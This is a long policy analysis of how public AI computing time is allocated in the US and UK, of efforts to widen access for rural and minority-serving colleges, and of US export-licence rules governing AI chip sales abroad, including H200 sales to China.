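Every programme has to decide what counts as a good use of its chips, which influences what people study. ACCESS gives a researcher one project for each grant that has already passed scientific review. A researcher with no grant gets only one project, and reviewers have to judge the scientific value of the work as well as the computing plan. Relying on earlier grant reviews avoids assessing the same science twice, but whoever awards the grants then largely decides who gets the computing. Since April 2025, for example, NSF has cancelled many grants that the Trump administration considered too focused on diversity, equity and inclusion, including some on detecting deepfakes. Researchers who lose their grants can still apply to ACCESS, but on worse terms.

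The priority fields in Britain's 2026 call were engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery. Reviewers scored each proposal on how well it fitted these fields. AI safety was not among them, so someone who wanted 156,000 hours to look for rare dangerous behaviour in a model would have had to present the work as belonging to one of the listed fields. The UK's AI Security Institute has priority access to the machines, but that doesn't help an independent researcher who wants to check the institute's conclusions.

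The list also left out the subjects where interest in AI is growing fastest. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes a study by the consultancy Technopolis that counted references to AI in five years of publications. References rose most in the arts and humanities, by more than 200%. This suggests that a list based on existing strengths will miss some new uses, though the priorities may still have been right, because a field that starts from almost nothing can grow quickly without needing many chips.

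Another British criterion rewarded previous use of GPUs. This helps avoid spending public money on projects that fail because nobody knows how to run them, but it makes large awards harder to get for researchers who have never had access to GPUs. The Gateway route can help these researchers get started, much as Explore does in the United States.

Governments could steer research towards safety by reserving computing time for it, as INCITE does for early-career researchers. If the British call had reserved 5% of its GPU hours, for example, safety researchers would have had 400,000, enough for two searches for a one-in-a-million behaviour and about 170 rounds of 10,000 long tests. Every other field would have had 5% less time. NAIRR has no fixed quota for safety, but it comes closer to steering research that way because its goals include making AI more interpretable, secure and trustworthy.

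### Depending on donated computing

Donations let NAIRR offer newer and more varied technology than NSF could have bought, at little public cost. But donors can stop giving, and they choose what to give. The month on DGX servers that Nvidia offers, for example, suits a single large training run better than measurements that continue for years. Researchers who get free access to a company's products also learn to use them, and many will later buy the same products with grant money.

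The more serious problem for oversight is that some donors make the models that need scrutiny. A researcher who studies Anthropic's or OpenAI's models with free credits from those companies depends on them to continue the work. Even if the companies never interfere, a researcher who hopes for a renewal may choose a question less awkward for them. NSF and the operations centre can reduce this risk by deciding who receives the credits themselves and by keeping enough public machines for anyone studying open-weight models, but closed models will still be available only on their developers' terms.

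In October 2026, Nvidia pledged to donate computing time worth $250 million over five years to AI safety researchers in the UK, through British cloud companies, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research*. At the 2023 rental price, $50 million a year would buy about 9 million H100 hours, slightly more than the entire 2026 Open Access round. The actual amount depends on how Nvidia values the computing time. If it delivers the full sum, a company that profits from rapid AI development will be among the largest supporters of British research into its dangers. Nvidia sells chips to most AI developers, so it has less reason than any one of them to protect a particular model, but it would have an obvious stake in research relevant to whether the whole industry should slow down.

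### Whether access raises research output

Most programmes measure success by what their users produce. ACCESS, for example, counts 4,542 publications that cite it. This count shows that people use the machines for real research, but not how many of those papers they would have written without ACCESS.

The British government commissioned London Economics, a consultancy, to evaluate the first stage of AIRR, partly by surveying users. Salmon reports that 43 universities ran 414 projects, that about two-fifths of users said access had led to new innovations, products or services, and that the vast majority thought the benefits outweighed the effort of applying. Users were likely to respond favourably because they had received free time on one of the world's fastest computers, and the survey has no comparison group. A companion report estimates a return of £6 for every £1 of public spending on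 AI computing. Most of that return must be still to come, since Isambard-AI opened fully only in 2025.

The evaluation also found that demand was starting to strain AIRR's capacity. The Technopolis forecast of future demand is harder to believe. Its figure for current demand is 33 to 40 billion H100 hours a year, which would keep about 4 million chips busy around the clock. If that is for the UK alone, it is at least a quarter of the world's AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025.

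Individual users can sometimes compare their work before and after they got access. Feng Liu, who develops AI for epilepsy care at the Stevens Institute of Technology in New Jersey, told Government Technology that NAIRR cut the time to train a model from a few weeks to a few days and helped the group finish a paper. The gain in speed is plausible, but it is impossible to tell from one case whether the paper would still have appeared, only later, without NAIRR.

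Apon, Ngo, Payne and Wilson published a more systematic study, *Assessing the effect of high performance computing capabilities on academic research output* (2015). They estimated how efficiently departments at American universities turned their resources into research, and whether those with a supercomputer on campus did better. They found a benefit in chemistry, civil engineering, physics and history, but not in computer science, economics or English. Few historians used supercomputers, so the benefit in history probably came from other advantages of universities that can afford such machines. Those advantages may also explain some of the apparent benefit in chemistry and physics, and some of the link with citations that Hao and colleagues found.

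Comparing successful applicants with rejected ones would remove only some of these differences, because reviewers try to pick the people most likely to succeed. In the United States there are also few rejected applicants to study, since ACCESS approves more than nine in ten.

Britain's partial lottery offers a much better test because some middle-tier projects get their hours by chance. Researchers could follow the winners and losers of each draw for several years and compare what they publish. Any large difference would probably be due to the computing time. The samples would be small, because one round can support at most 160 projects and only some of them would enter a draw. Some losers would also find chips elsewhere, so the comparison would understate the value of access. Still, officials would only need to record who entered each draw, and combining a few rounds might give a clear answer.

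## Widening access in rural and underserved areas

Almost any researcher at an American university can apply for time on a national supercomputer, but R1 universities account for about three-quarters of the use. Newer programmes try to reach more rural campuses, two-year community colleges, tribal colleges (run by Native American nations) and other minority-serving institutions, such as historically Black universities. Supporters give several reasons for funding these programmes, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

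### How large the gap is

Allen and Taufer compared what 146 R1 universities spent on computing research in the 2024 financial year. The median was $6.1 million in EPSCoR states and $14.9 million in other states. EPSCoR states get little federal research money and often have large rural populations.

Some of this gap probably reflects size, since the figures are not per researcher. They also cover all computing research, not just chips. But the comparison includes only R1 universities, which do the most research, so it leaves out the colleges that probably have the least. Allen and Taufer say there is little systematic data on regional and mainly undergraduate institutions. The evidence on those institutions is mostly testimony from people who work with them. Campus Technology's *Internet2* (2026), an interview with Dana Brunson of the university network Internet2, describes a real division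 between campuses that have research computing and those that don't.

The gap may be growing. In a survey of 57 American departments that award doctorates in computing, research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in a single year, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles barely changed. In the 2025 financial year, NSF also made about 20% fewer new grants and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%, although its total funding held steady. ACCESS favours researchers with grants, so those who miss out on grants may also get less computing time.

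### Fairness to taxpayers and students

Whether it is fair for a small group of universities, the R1s, to account for 77% of the use of national supercomputers depends on what the machines are for. The share seems unfair because people in every state pay for them. But if taxpayers are buying the best science, computing time should go to the best projects, wherever they are, and the share could be fair because R1 universities do most of the country's research.

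A selection process is less fair when it rewards something other than good science. Brookings' *How the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource can pilot inclusive AI*, written in the first year of the NAIRR pilot, reported that the program received more than 150 proposals in its first round and supported 35 projects. Large research universities won a considerable share, partly because the deadline was tight and the pilot took applications first-come, first-served. This put colleges without a grants office at a disadvantage, regardless of the quality of their proposals. Brookings suggested reserving some computing time for smaller institutions that needed longer to apply.

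The argument is stronger for students. An undergraduate has no research record to compete on, and an introductory course needs very little computing. In Government Technology's *National Research Platform to Democratize AI Computing for Higher Ed*, Frank Würthwein, who runs the San Diego Supercomputer Center, projects that a shared national service with a million students could provide AI computing for at most $10 per student per year. Even if the true cost were five times as high, it would be hard to justify excluding students because of where they enrolled. Fairness therefore supports giving every student a basic amount of computing, but not giving every university an equal share.

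### Talent that would otherwise be lost

Allen and Taufer point out that regional and mainly undergraduate colleges introduce research to many students who would not otherwise consider it. If those colleges can't offer any work with modern AI, some capable people will never find out they are good at it, though nobody has measured how many. A gifted student can sometimes transfer to a larger university, but that is much harder for someone with a job or children.

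Reaching such people can take little computing time. Sonoma State University in California runs ChemCompute, a website that lets people do computational chemistry on national supercomputers. White and colleagues counted 1,873 users in the 16 months to December 2023. Across all websites of this kind, the average user consumed about 3,500 ACCESS credits, less than 1% of the limit for the smallest type of award. Under the talent argument, few of these users would have to become researchers to justify that much computing time.

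But the obstacle may be lecturers' own time rather than computing time, and free GPU hours are of little use to a lecturer too busy to use them. Allen and Taufer describe lecturers with heavy teaching loads who also have to write proposals, manage budgets and file reports, often without the administrative help that a larger university provides. NSF had a programme for early-career computing researchers at less research-intensive universities, but the programme's latest call for proposals is archived and inactive.

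### Local problems and local economies

Researchers in farming regions are more likely to know what farmers need and to have access to fields where they can collect data. Sonoma State staff, for example, are working with a local vineyard on using drones, robots and AI to manage it. The University of Arkansas hopes to use shared computing for research on food systems, supply chains and health care.

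This is a good reason to support researchers in those places, but not necessarily to put chips there. The vineyard project, for example, uses a pool of machines spread across the country. Large universities can also study rural problems if they have the data. It is too early to say whether any of this work has increased harvests or improved anyone's health.

Rural hospitals can't simply send patient records to a shared machine. They need a "regulated data enclave", a secure system that meets the legal requirements for sensitive data. The Coalition for Academic Scientific Computation (CASC), an association of more than 110 universities and computing centres, argues in *Regional Collaboration as Strategic Infrastructure* that one institution may be unable to justify the cost of an enclave but a group of dozens probably could. This supports building shared regional facilities for medical research,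 as well as providing more hours on existing machines.

The economic argument is weaker. CASC tells state governments that investing in shared computing will bring growth, skilled workers and industry partnerships, but it gives no estimate of the return, and its members run the kind of centres that would receive the money. Smith, Gemmill and colleagues (2025), in *Application of the Cyberinfrastructure Production Function Model to R1 Institutions*, found positive returns from spending on computing and the staff who support it. However, they studied only R1 universities, the relationship between spending and returns varied from one university to another, and the returns they measured went to the universities. The surrounding region may get much less if graduates move away or companies elsewhere commercialise the research.

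Computing may also be a poor place to start, because a business that can't borrow money to buy equipment won't gain much from a supercomputer at the state university. In *Supporting rural communities amid the data center boom*, Turner Lee (2026) told a Congressional subcommittee that investment in rural communities was declining and that local entrepreneurs were struggling to raise capital.

### More people able to examine AI

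Widening access could also bring in people who notice faults in AI models that few employees of a San Francisco company could recognise. An agricultural adviser in Oklahoma can spot bad advice about drought, and a speaker of a Native American language can tell when a model produces made-up words.

Much of this testing needs only an account with the AI company. Some work needs the model itself, and a trillion-parameter model takes 16 H100s, which a regional centre could provide even if a small college could not. There is at least one example of such scrutiny from an EPSCoR state, the University of Louisiana at Lafayette's NAIRR project on AI coding assistants.

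One project is weak evidence, but the argument doesn't depend on large numbers, because a single researcher who finds and publishes a serious fault helps everyone who uses the model. This benefit also depends on researchers being free to choose awkward questions. The newest American programmes don't particularly encourage this, as they mostly aim to help people use AI in science and business.

### Pooling machines on the National Research Platform

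The National Research Platform (NRP) combines computers on many campuses into what looks to the user like a single machine. *The National Research Platform* (Weitzel, Graves and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways for a campus to connect its computers, depending on how much of the upkeep it wants to hand over. It can let NRP staff control the hardware remotely, including the operating system and updates. It can install the operating system itself and leave the rest to NRP. In special cases, it can keep running its own cluster and link it to NRP's.

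A program called Kubernetes then keeps track of every computer in the pool. A researcher asks for a particular type of GPU, or lists several that would do, and Kubernetes finds a free one, possibly thousands of kilometres away. Students can pick a type of machine from a menu in an ordinary web browser and start writing code.

In spring 2025 the platform had more than 1,400 GPUs in over 420 computers at more than 70 sites, four times as many GPUs as NSF had originally paid for. Some campuses contribute equipment so that they no longer have to maintain it, and others because certain NSF grants for campus equipment require the recipient to make 20% of it available to outsiders. Some institutions contribute only space, electricity and a network connection for equipment that another institution bought.

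In 2024, 525 research groups at 50 campuses used the platform. The campuses included 23 minority-serving institutions, some community colleges, and sites in a dozen EPSCoR states. The groups averaged roughly 7,000 GPU hours each, more than twice the smallest ACCESS award on DeltaAI, although many of the platform's chips are much slower than DeltaAI's. This is impressive reach, but Weitzel and colleagues don't break down the hours by type of campus, so a few large universities could account for most of them, and some minority-serving institutions are themselves large and well funded.

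The platform is best suited to the many small jobs that most teaching and a lot of research require. It can't replace a supercomputer, because the connections between distant campuses are too slow for training a large model.

Würthwein, also the platform's executive director, argues that it saves institutions the most money on staff. Even the University of California, San Diego, has struggled to keep its own cluster affordable, and he says almost no university is large enough to spread the cost of the experts it needs. He wants to expand the platform to 100 institutions and eventually to 1,000 colleges with a million students in total. At $10 per student, a college with 1,000 students would pay $10,000 a year, a small fraction of the cost of employing one engineer.

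### Regional consortia

Universities can also share computing with their neighbours. CASC describes four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Example | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members share a building for their machines | Massachusetts Green High Performance Computing Center | Cheaper to run | High initial cost |
| Members share one supercomputer | Alpine, in the Rocky Mountain states | Easy for small members to join | Agreeing who gets how much time |
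| Members keep their own machines and share part of them | OneOklahoma Cyberinfrastructure Initiative | Members stay independent | Making different systems work together |
| State government and private donors pay for a large system | Empire AI, in New York | Large investment | Depends on political support |

Small colleges have the most to gain from sharing fixed costs. If a computing centre needs four engineers, each costing $150,000 a year including benefits, a college on its own would pay $600,000 a year before buying any chips. Twenty colleges sharing the centre could pay $30,000 each. A member may also be able to keep its access in a bad year without paying more, whereas a college with its own cluster has to pay the full price of a replacement or go without.

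Small members of a consortium risk being shut out of decisions by larger ones. CASC warns that a consortium in which small partners merely use services others designed is "hosting" rather than collaboration. It recommends giving every member meaningful representation and counting staff time and training as contributions, as well as cash. This slows decisions, but a tribal or community college that mainly needs computing for classes could easily lose out if research universities write all the rules about whose jobs run first.

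The most ambitious new group is the Southeast Regional SI Computing Consortium ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI). According to *U of A Joins Consortium to Power Computing and Research* (Albertson, 2026), it began in October 2026 with universities in ten states, from Oklahoma to South Carolina, which had already invested about $1 billion in AI between them. The founders include Mississippi's two largest research universities and two of the richest in Texas, so members in poorer states may be able to use machines they could never buy. None of the fifteen founders named is a community college, a tribal college or a historically Black university. How much those institutions benefit will depend on whether the consortium admits them later, and on what terms.

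### NSF's hubs pay for staff but not chips

In July 2026 NSF announced a programme of state and regional AI infrastructure hubs because, it said, access to AI infrastructure was "highly uneven" across the country. *U.S. National Science Foundation State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026) provides about $100 million for roughly ten hubs. Each hub is a consortium of universities and colleges, ideally with companies, charities and state or local governments, and typically gets $4 million to $12 million over five years.

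NSF's money can pay for engineers, advisers who help researchers use the machines, training for lecturers, new course materials and running the consortium. It can't pay for chips, storage, networking or cloud services. Applicants must show that they already have enough computing or are acquiring it, and that it will last for the full five years.

At $150,000 per person, the smallest typical award would pay for about five staff and the largest for sixteen, if none of the money went to courses or coordination. That would be a lot of help for a region that already has machines, but buying them may cost several times as much as the grant. The 760-GPU system that Texas A&M was buying cost $45 million, more than seven times what the median R1 university in an EPSCoR state spends on all computing research in a year. Even 128 GPUs would cost about $7.6 million at the same price per GPU.

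Poorer regions have several ways to cover the cost. NSF says that Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Dell and some philanthropic organisations intend to support participants, though it does not say how much they will give or to whom. NSF also strongly encourages, but does not require, contributions from state governments. A consortium can rent cloud computing instead of buying a machine, or count equipment it already owns. It can also partner with a richer state, which is probably the most realistic option for many.

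But joining a large group means sharing the grant. If a consortium covering ten states won $12 million, each state's share would average $240,000 a year, enough to pay one or two engineers. NSF makes only one award per state or region. An institution can also take part in only one proposal, so a small university that joins a large regional bid can't lead a smaller local one.

Other rules favour regions that are already ahead. NSF expects to give larger awards to hubs with more computing and more users. It published the rules on 31 July and set the first deadline for 4 November, which left just over three months to assemble a consortium and find money for hardware. Regions that need longer can apply for planning grants and enter at a later annual deadline, but the money may be gone by then, since ten awards averaging $10 million would use up the whole $100 million.

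Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that regional partners would pool resources to obtain more computing than any federal programme could achieve alone. This is hard to take literally, because the federal government already owns some of the world's largest supercomputers. The programme's real appeal to the federal government is that others pay for the chips. It could attract a good deal of state and private money, but probably least in places where such money is already scarce. NSF could reduce this problem by reserving some hubs for EPSCoR states and letting those hubs spend part of their grants on computing time.

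### Data centres in rural areas

Many rural areas will soon have far more AI chips nearby than any university has. *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (Seets and Radde, 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis of an industry database, reports that 67% of planned American data centres are in rural areas, compared with 13% of those already operating. Of the planned sites, 39% are in counties that have no data centre yet.

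These are counts of data centres, not chips, and "planned" includes sites where a company holds land but has not started building. Even if companies built all 1,556 planned centres, more than two-thirds of the country's data centres would still be in urban areas. But the change is large, and three-quarters of the planned sites are in the South and Midwest.

Living next to a data centre doesn't give anyone access to its computers. The owner rents them out over the internet or uses them itself, and a customer across the road pays the same as one on another continent. Darbro, in an article for a University of Chicago sustainability forum, lists other benefits for residents: temporary construction work, some permanent jobs for technicians and security staff, and tax revenue.

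Residents also bear some of the burden of data centres. Investigate Midwest's *Data centers have moved into rural America. So have the concerns* (2026) reports a survey of about 1,000 American adults in which rural residents were the most worried about data centres. Their greatest concern was higher electricity bills, followed by loss of farmland and overuse of water. In Box Elder County, Utah, 6,000 people signed a letter against a planned 40,000-acre AI campus that county commissioners had approved unanimously. The commissioners said they had received details of its energy project only at the last minute.

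None of the projects Darbro describes gives residents computing time. The nearest existing arrangement is on the National Research Platform, where a campus can host another institution's equipment and researchers on both campuses can use the whole pool. A county could ask for something similar in return for rezoning land or reducing a company's taxes. If a data centre with 100,000 H100s set aside a thousandth of them for local colleges, the colleges would get 876,000 GPU hours a year, worth about $4.9 million at the 2023 rental price. That would support nearly 300 projects the size of the smallest ACCESS award.

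A company might readily agree to provide computing time, since it would be giving up little. But a county may do better to ask for cash, which it could spend on computing, lower electricity bills or a new clinic. Computing time is worth having only if the local colleges have people who can use it.

Native American nations may have a stronger bargaining position because they govern their own land and can sometimes approve projects faster. In *The Future of AI Runs Through Indian Country*, Brunson, Previdi and colleagues (2025) argue that these nations should own and operate computing facilities instead of only leasing out land. A nation that owned a facility could reserve chips for a tribal college, while one that only leased out the land would need to get this written into the lease. Brunson and colleagues accept that few nations could finance a large project alone. Their closest example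 is the Navajo Nation's Innava data centre in Albuquerque, which opened alongside a training centre that prepares young Navajo people for jobs in cybersecurity and data services. This training is valuable, but they describe no arrangement that gives tribal colleges time on a data centre's chips.

### Whether colleges need machines of their own

For most research, putting machines on small campuses is wasteful because researchers can use a supercomputer from anywhere. ACCESS approves most projects quickly, so a college would usually get more computing for its money by helping its staff apply than by buying a few GPUs.

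Some institutions still need computers on site. The law prevents some data from leaving a campus or hospital, and a tribal government may want to keep control of records about its members. A class of thirty students needs machines that respond at once, without a wait in a queue. Students who want to become system administrators also need a machine they can practise on and are allowed to break.

None of these uses requires many chips. The National Research Platform expects each college to own roughly enough for its classes and to share whatever it isn't using. This seems sensible, because researchers elsewhere can use the machines at night and during holidays, when classes aren't using them.

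### The shortage of skilled staff

Many small colleges lack people more than they lack chips. Brookings found that less wealthy research universities often had too few AI researchers and technical support staff, and that better GPUs would not solve this. It was especially concerned about historically Black universities and other minority-serving institutions, where computer science had been underfunded for decades. CASC says much the same about universities in general, and adds that staff who leave during budget cuts often don't come back.

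An Austrian project suggests why staff matter so much. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) describes a shared system for scholars of subjects such as history and literature, most of whom had never used a supercomputer. The chips and network were standard products, and most of the engineering work went into the software that lets people log in with their university accounts, records how much each project uses, and makes AI models available through an ordinary web connection. A college that gets a grant only for GPUs would still need staff to do this work.

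The United States has tried to fill the gap with volunteers and professional networks. By 2021, more than 700 "Campus Champions" at over 300 institutions were helping colleagues use national supercomputers, according to *Strategies for Democratization of Supercomputing* (2021). ACCESS has since served 2,082 institutions, so if the number of champions has not grown much, most of those institutions have none. Researchers still need this help, since much of the delay in starting an ACCESS project comes after they have received hours on a machine.

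The shortage of advisers and engineers at many colleges is the best argument for the way NSF designed its hubs. A hub could employ someone who spends one day a week at each of five community colleges, none of which could justify a full-time post.

Another NSF programme, *TechAccess* (2026), is for people outside research. It offers $1 million a year for three years to one organisation in each state and territory and in the District of Columbia, up to 56 in all. These "coordination hubs" will help small businesses, local governments and others adopt AI, and will keep a public list of the training and equipment available in each state. NSF plans to choose ten hubs in the first round, twenty in the second and the rest in the third. Proposals for the second and third rounds are due in January and July 2027.

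Every state can get the same amount, so Wyoming, with about 600,000 people, can receive as much as California, with about 39 million. This helps small states much more than the infrastructure hubs do. The Department of Agriculture will also connect the hubs to Cooperative Extension, the network of advisers that public universities send to work with farmers. A farmer is more likely to take advice about AI from someone who already visits the farm. But TechAccess pays for advice, planning and training, not for research computing, so it won't give researchers at tribal colleges more GPU hours.

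### Broadband

Turner Lee told Congress that the digital divide still shuts many rural workers, farmers and businesses out of the digital economy. People without a usable internet connection can't use a supercomputer remotely. For most people who do have one, broadband is less of an obstacle than it may seem, because the computation runs on the remote machine. Sending a program and reading the results takes very little data, and a student can use a science website from a basic laptop.

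Large datasets can take hours to upload over a slow connection. If a farm's drones collect 100 gigabytes of images, uploading them takes about 11 hours at 20 megabits a second, compared with 13 minutes at a gigabit a second, a speed that a well-connected campus can reach. A farm that has to act on the images the same day would do better to process them on a small computer on site and send only the results. So better broadband would most help researchers who collect data in the field and students who study at home. It would do little for a campus that already has a fast connection but nobody to help researchers use it.

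### Idle and ageing machines

Small clusters often stand idle, and pooling them doesn't fully solve the problem. Average GPU utilisation on the National Research Platform, which pools such clusters, rose from 21% to 31% after it introduced reservations for one popular chip, the A100. That is a big improvement for a change in booking rules, but more than two-thirds of the capacity was still unused.

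Idle time can make owning chips more expensive than renting them. At the price Texas A&M was paying, a GPU costs about $59,000, including its share of the rest of the system. Over five years, that comes to $1.35 an hour if the chip runs constantly. If it is busy 31% of the time, each hour of use costs $4.30, and at 21% it costs $6.30, before electricity and staff. Renting an H100 in 2023 cost about $5.60 an hour. A college should therefore buy only as much capacity as it can keep busy, or share any excess from the day the machine arrives.

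A chip's age matters less for teaching than for research. In the Brown University timings, a group with four RTX 3090 desktop chips would take nearly ten times as long to train a small model as a group with four H100s. The National Research Platform still includes chips older than the RTX 3090, and they work well for a first course in machine learning. A college has a problem if it buys a cluster with a single grant and has no money to replace it five years later. A consortium can stagger its purchases so that some member always has recent chips, which no small college can do alone.

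## How export licences divide AI chips between countries

ACCESS, NAIRR and their counterparts abroad share out chips that a country already has. The US government partly determines which countries get chips, because sellers need a US licence to export advanced AI chips to many foreign buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, handles the applications.

### How a licence works

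BIS decides whether a chip needs a licence mainly from its "total processing performance" (TPP). TPP is in effect the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). The H100 does 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,824. Its TPP is the same with 8-bit numbers, so the measure avoids the precision problem of the EU and state thresholds.

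The seller applies for the licence. Anyone who later reexports the chip, meaning they send it on to another restricted country or buyer, needs permission too. The US government also claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so a chip made in TSMC's factories in Taiwan needs the same licence as one made in Arizona.

Whether an AI chip needs a US export licence depends on its destination and its buyer. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, needs a licence for most countries on three US lists. One list covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The other two cover much of the Middle East and Central Asia. The chip also needs a licence if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in an embargoed country,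 wherever the buyer operates.

Each application falls under a review policy. Officials expect to grant the licence under a presumption of approval, and they have no starting position under case-by-case review. Under a presumption of denial, they expect to refuse unless the applicant persuades them to make an exception, so many companies don't apply. When BIS dropped this presumption for some sales to China, it expected about 100 more applications a year.

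Companies also design chips to stay within the limits. Nvidia introduced the A800 and H800 for this purpose after the first restrictions on China, but the US government soon restricted those chips too, as Lehdonvirta and colleagues recount.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, during its last week in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, the fullest attempt any government has made to set national shares of AI chips. Earlier rules had mostly decided which countries to refuse. This one also decided how many chips most of the others could buy:

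| Group | Members | Limit on advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18 countries and territories, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | None |
| Embargoed countries | 23 countries, including China and Russia, plus Macau | Presumption of denial |
| Everyone else | Most of the world, including India, Mexico and Switzerland | About 50,000 per country |

The legal cap for the last group was 790 million TPP, or just under 50,000 H100s at 15,824 TPP each. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the figure as 50,000 chips. BIS would have presumed approval of licence applications until a country reached its cap and refused them after that. A government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls, clean energy and technology security.

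Fifty thousand H100s is about 3% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, but it is still a lot for a single project. If a country put its whole allowance into one cluster running at 40% of peak speed, it could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 58 days.

The cap was the same for every country it covered, whatever its size. India would have had one chip for every 28,000 people and Estonia one for every 28. The rule also divided the European Union, counting ten members as close allies and excluding seventeen, even though goods move freely between them.

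Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and didn't count towards the cap. The White House expected most orders from universities and hospitals to be this small. The exemption was generous for outside scrutiny of AI, since 1,700 H100s could hold about 100 copies of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example. But it also covered more than harmless small projects, because the same chips could train a model past the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in less than six months.

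Companies that met strict security standards could go well beyond the cap. An approved company from the United States or a close ally could build data centres in most of the world without separate licences if it kept at least 75% of its chips in allied countries and no more than 7% in any one country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half of their chips in the United States. A company with a million chips could have put 70,000 in Brazil, and none would have counted towards Brazil's cap. Approved companies from capped countries could buy up to 320,000 chips each over two years.

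So the cap mainly limited how many chips local companies without American approval could own, rather than how many could be in the country. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) identified several aims behind the rule: controlling the technology, promoting American products and gaining leverage in negotiations with other governments. Favouring approved American cloud companies served all of these aims.

The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. According to BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". The Associated Press's *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025) reported that the decision followed complaints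 from the technology industry and foreign governments.

BIS stopped enforcing the rule but left it in the regulations for another year and a half. Nobody ever had to comply with the caps, so there is no evidence of how they would have worked.

### Selling H200 chips to China

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved customers in China in exchange for 25% of the revenue. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips.

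The chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's newer chips are too powerful. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule.

The exporter then certifies that the sale won't delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity needed for American customers' chips. It must also show that exports of that chip to China and Macau, measured by TPP, will total no more than half of what it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. Both totals start from the chip's first commercial sale in the United States.

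Suppose Nvidia has shipped 1 million H200s to American customers. Each chip has a TPP of 15,824, so their combined TPP is about 15.8 billion. Exports to China can reach half that, 7.9 billion, or 500,000 chips. If Nvidia has already exported 450,000, it can apply to send another 50,000. If it ships 20,000 more to American customers, the limit rises by 10,000. If Nvidia sold H200s only in these two markets and used the whole allowance, China would get a third of them.

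In this example, 500,000 H200s would increase China's AI computing power by about a quarter, based on Epoch AI's estimates. The allowance would stop growing once American customers moved on to newer chips, because those chips don't count towards it. The condition also discourages companies from designing another chip just for China, since a chip with no American sales has an allowance of zero. But each chip model has its own allowance, so the rule doesn't limit China's total.

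The exporter must also describe the buyer's security and customer checks and confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places. The buyer's cloud customers may not pass on trained models to anyone not named in the licence application unless BIS agrees.

Finally, the chips have to pass through the United States, where an independent American laboratory tests a sample from each batch. A chip shipped straight from Taiwan to China still faces a presumption of denial. Importing the chips into the United States also triggers a 25% duty, which would add $7,500 to the price of a $30,000 chip. ArentFox Schiff suggests the duty may be how the government collects its share without breaking a law against charging for export licences.

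Even a complete application only earns a case-by-case review, and the buyer also needs permission from Beijing.

### How many chips reached China

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). More Chinese companies had become licensed buyers by then, but Li (2026) reported that the US and Chinese governments were still scrutinising the sales (*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*).

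The first Nvidia H200 chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, after China began issuing import licences case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. In practice, those chips had to go to Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. One company's full allowance would need about 145 megawatts.

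In November Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the latest quarter but had since stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) said the halt raised doubts about the future of the arrangement. Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia had left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next forecast. At $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips, equivalent to about 4% of China's estimated AI computing power. Smugglers had probably brought several times as many chips into China by the end of 2025.

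### Chinese companies abroad and five more countries

In November 2023, BIS began requiring a licence to sell AI chips to a Chinese company's data centre in a third country such as Malaysia. The Diffusion Rule moved that requirement into a section that BIS then stopped enforcing, which left some sellers unsure whether they could still supply these data centres. On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the requirement still applied to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country.

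The guidance let "bona fide" data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had, but BIS had not defined "bona fide", as Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) pointed out in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. They advised sellers to check who owns each customer, because a local company may have a Chinese parent.

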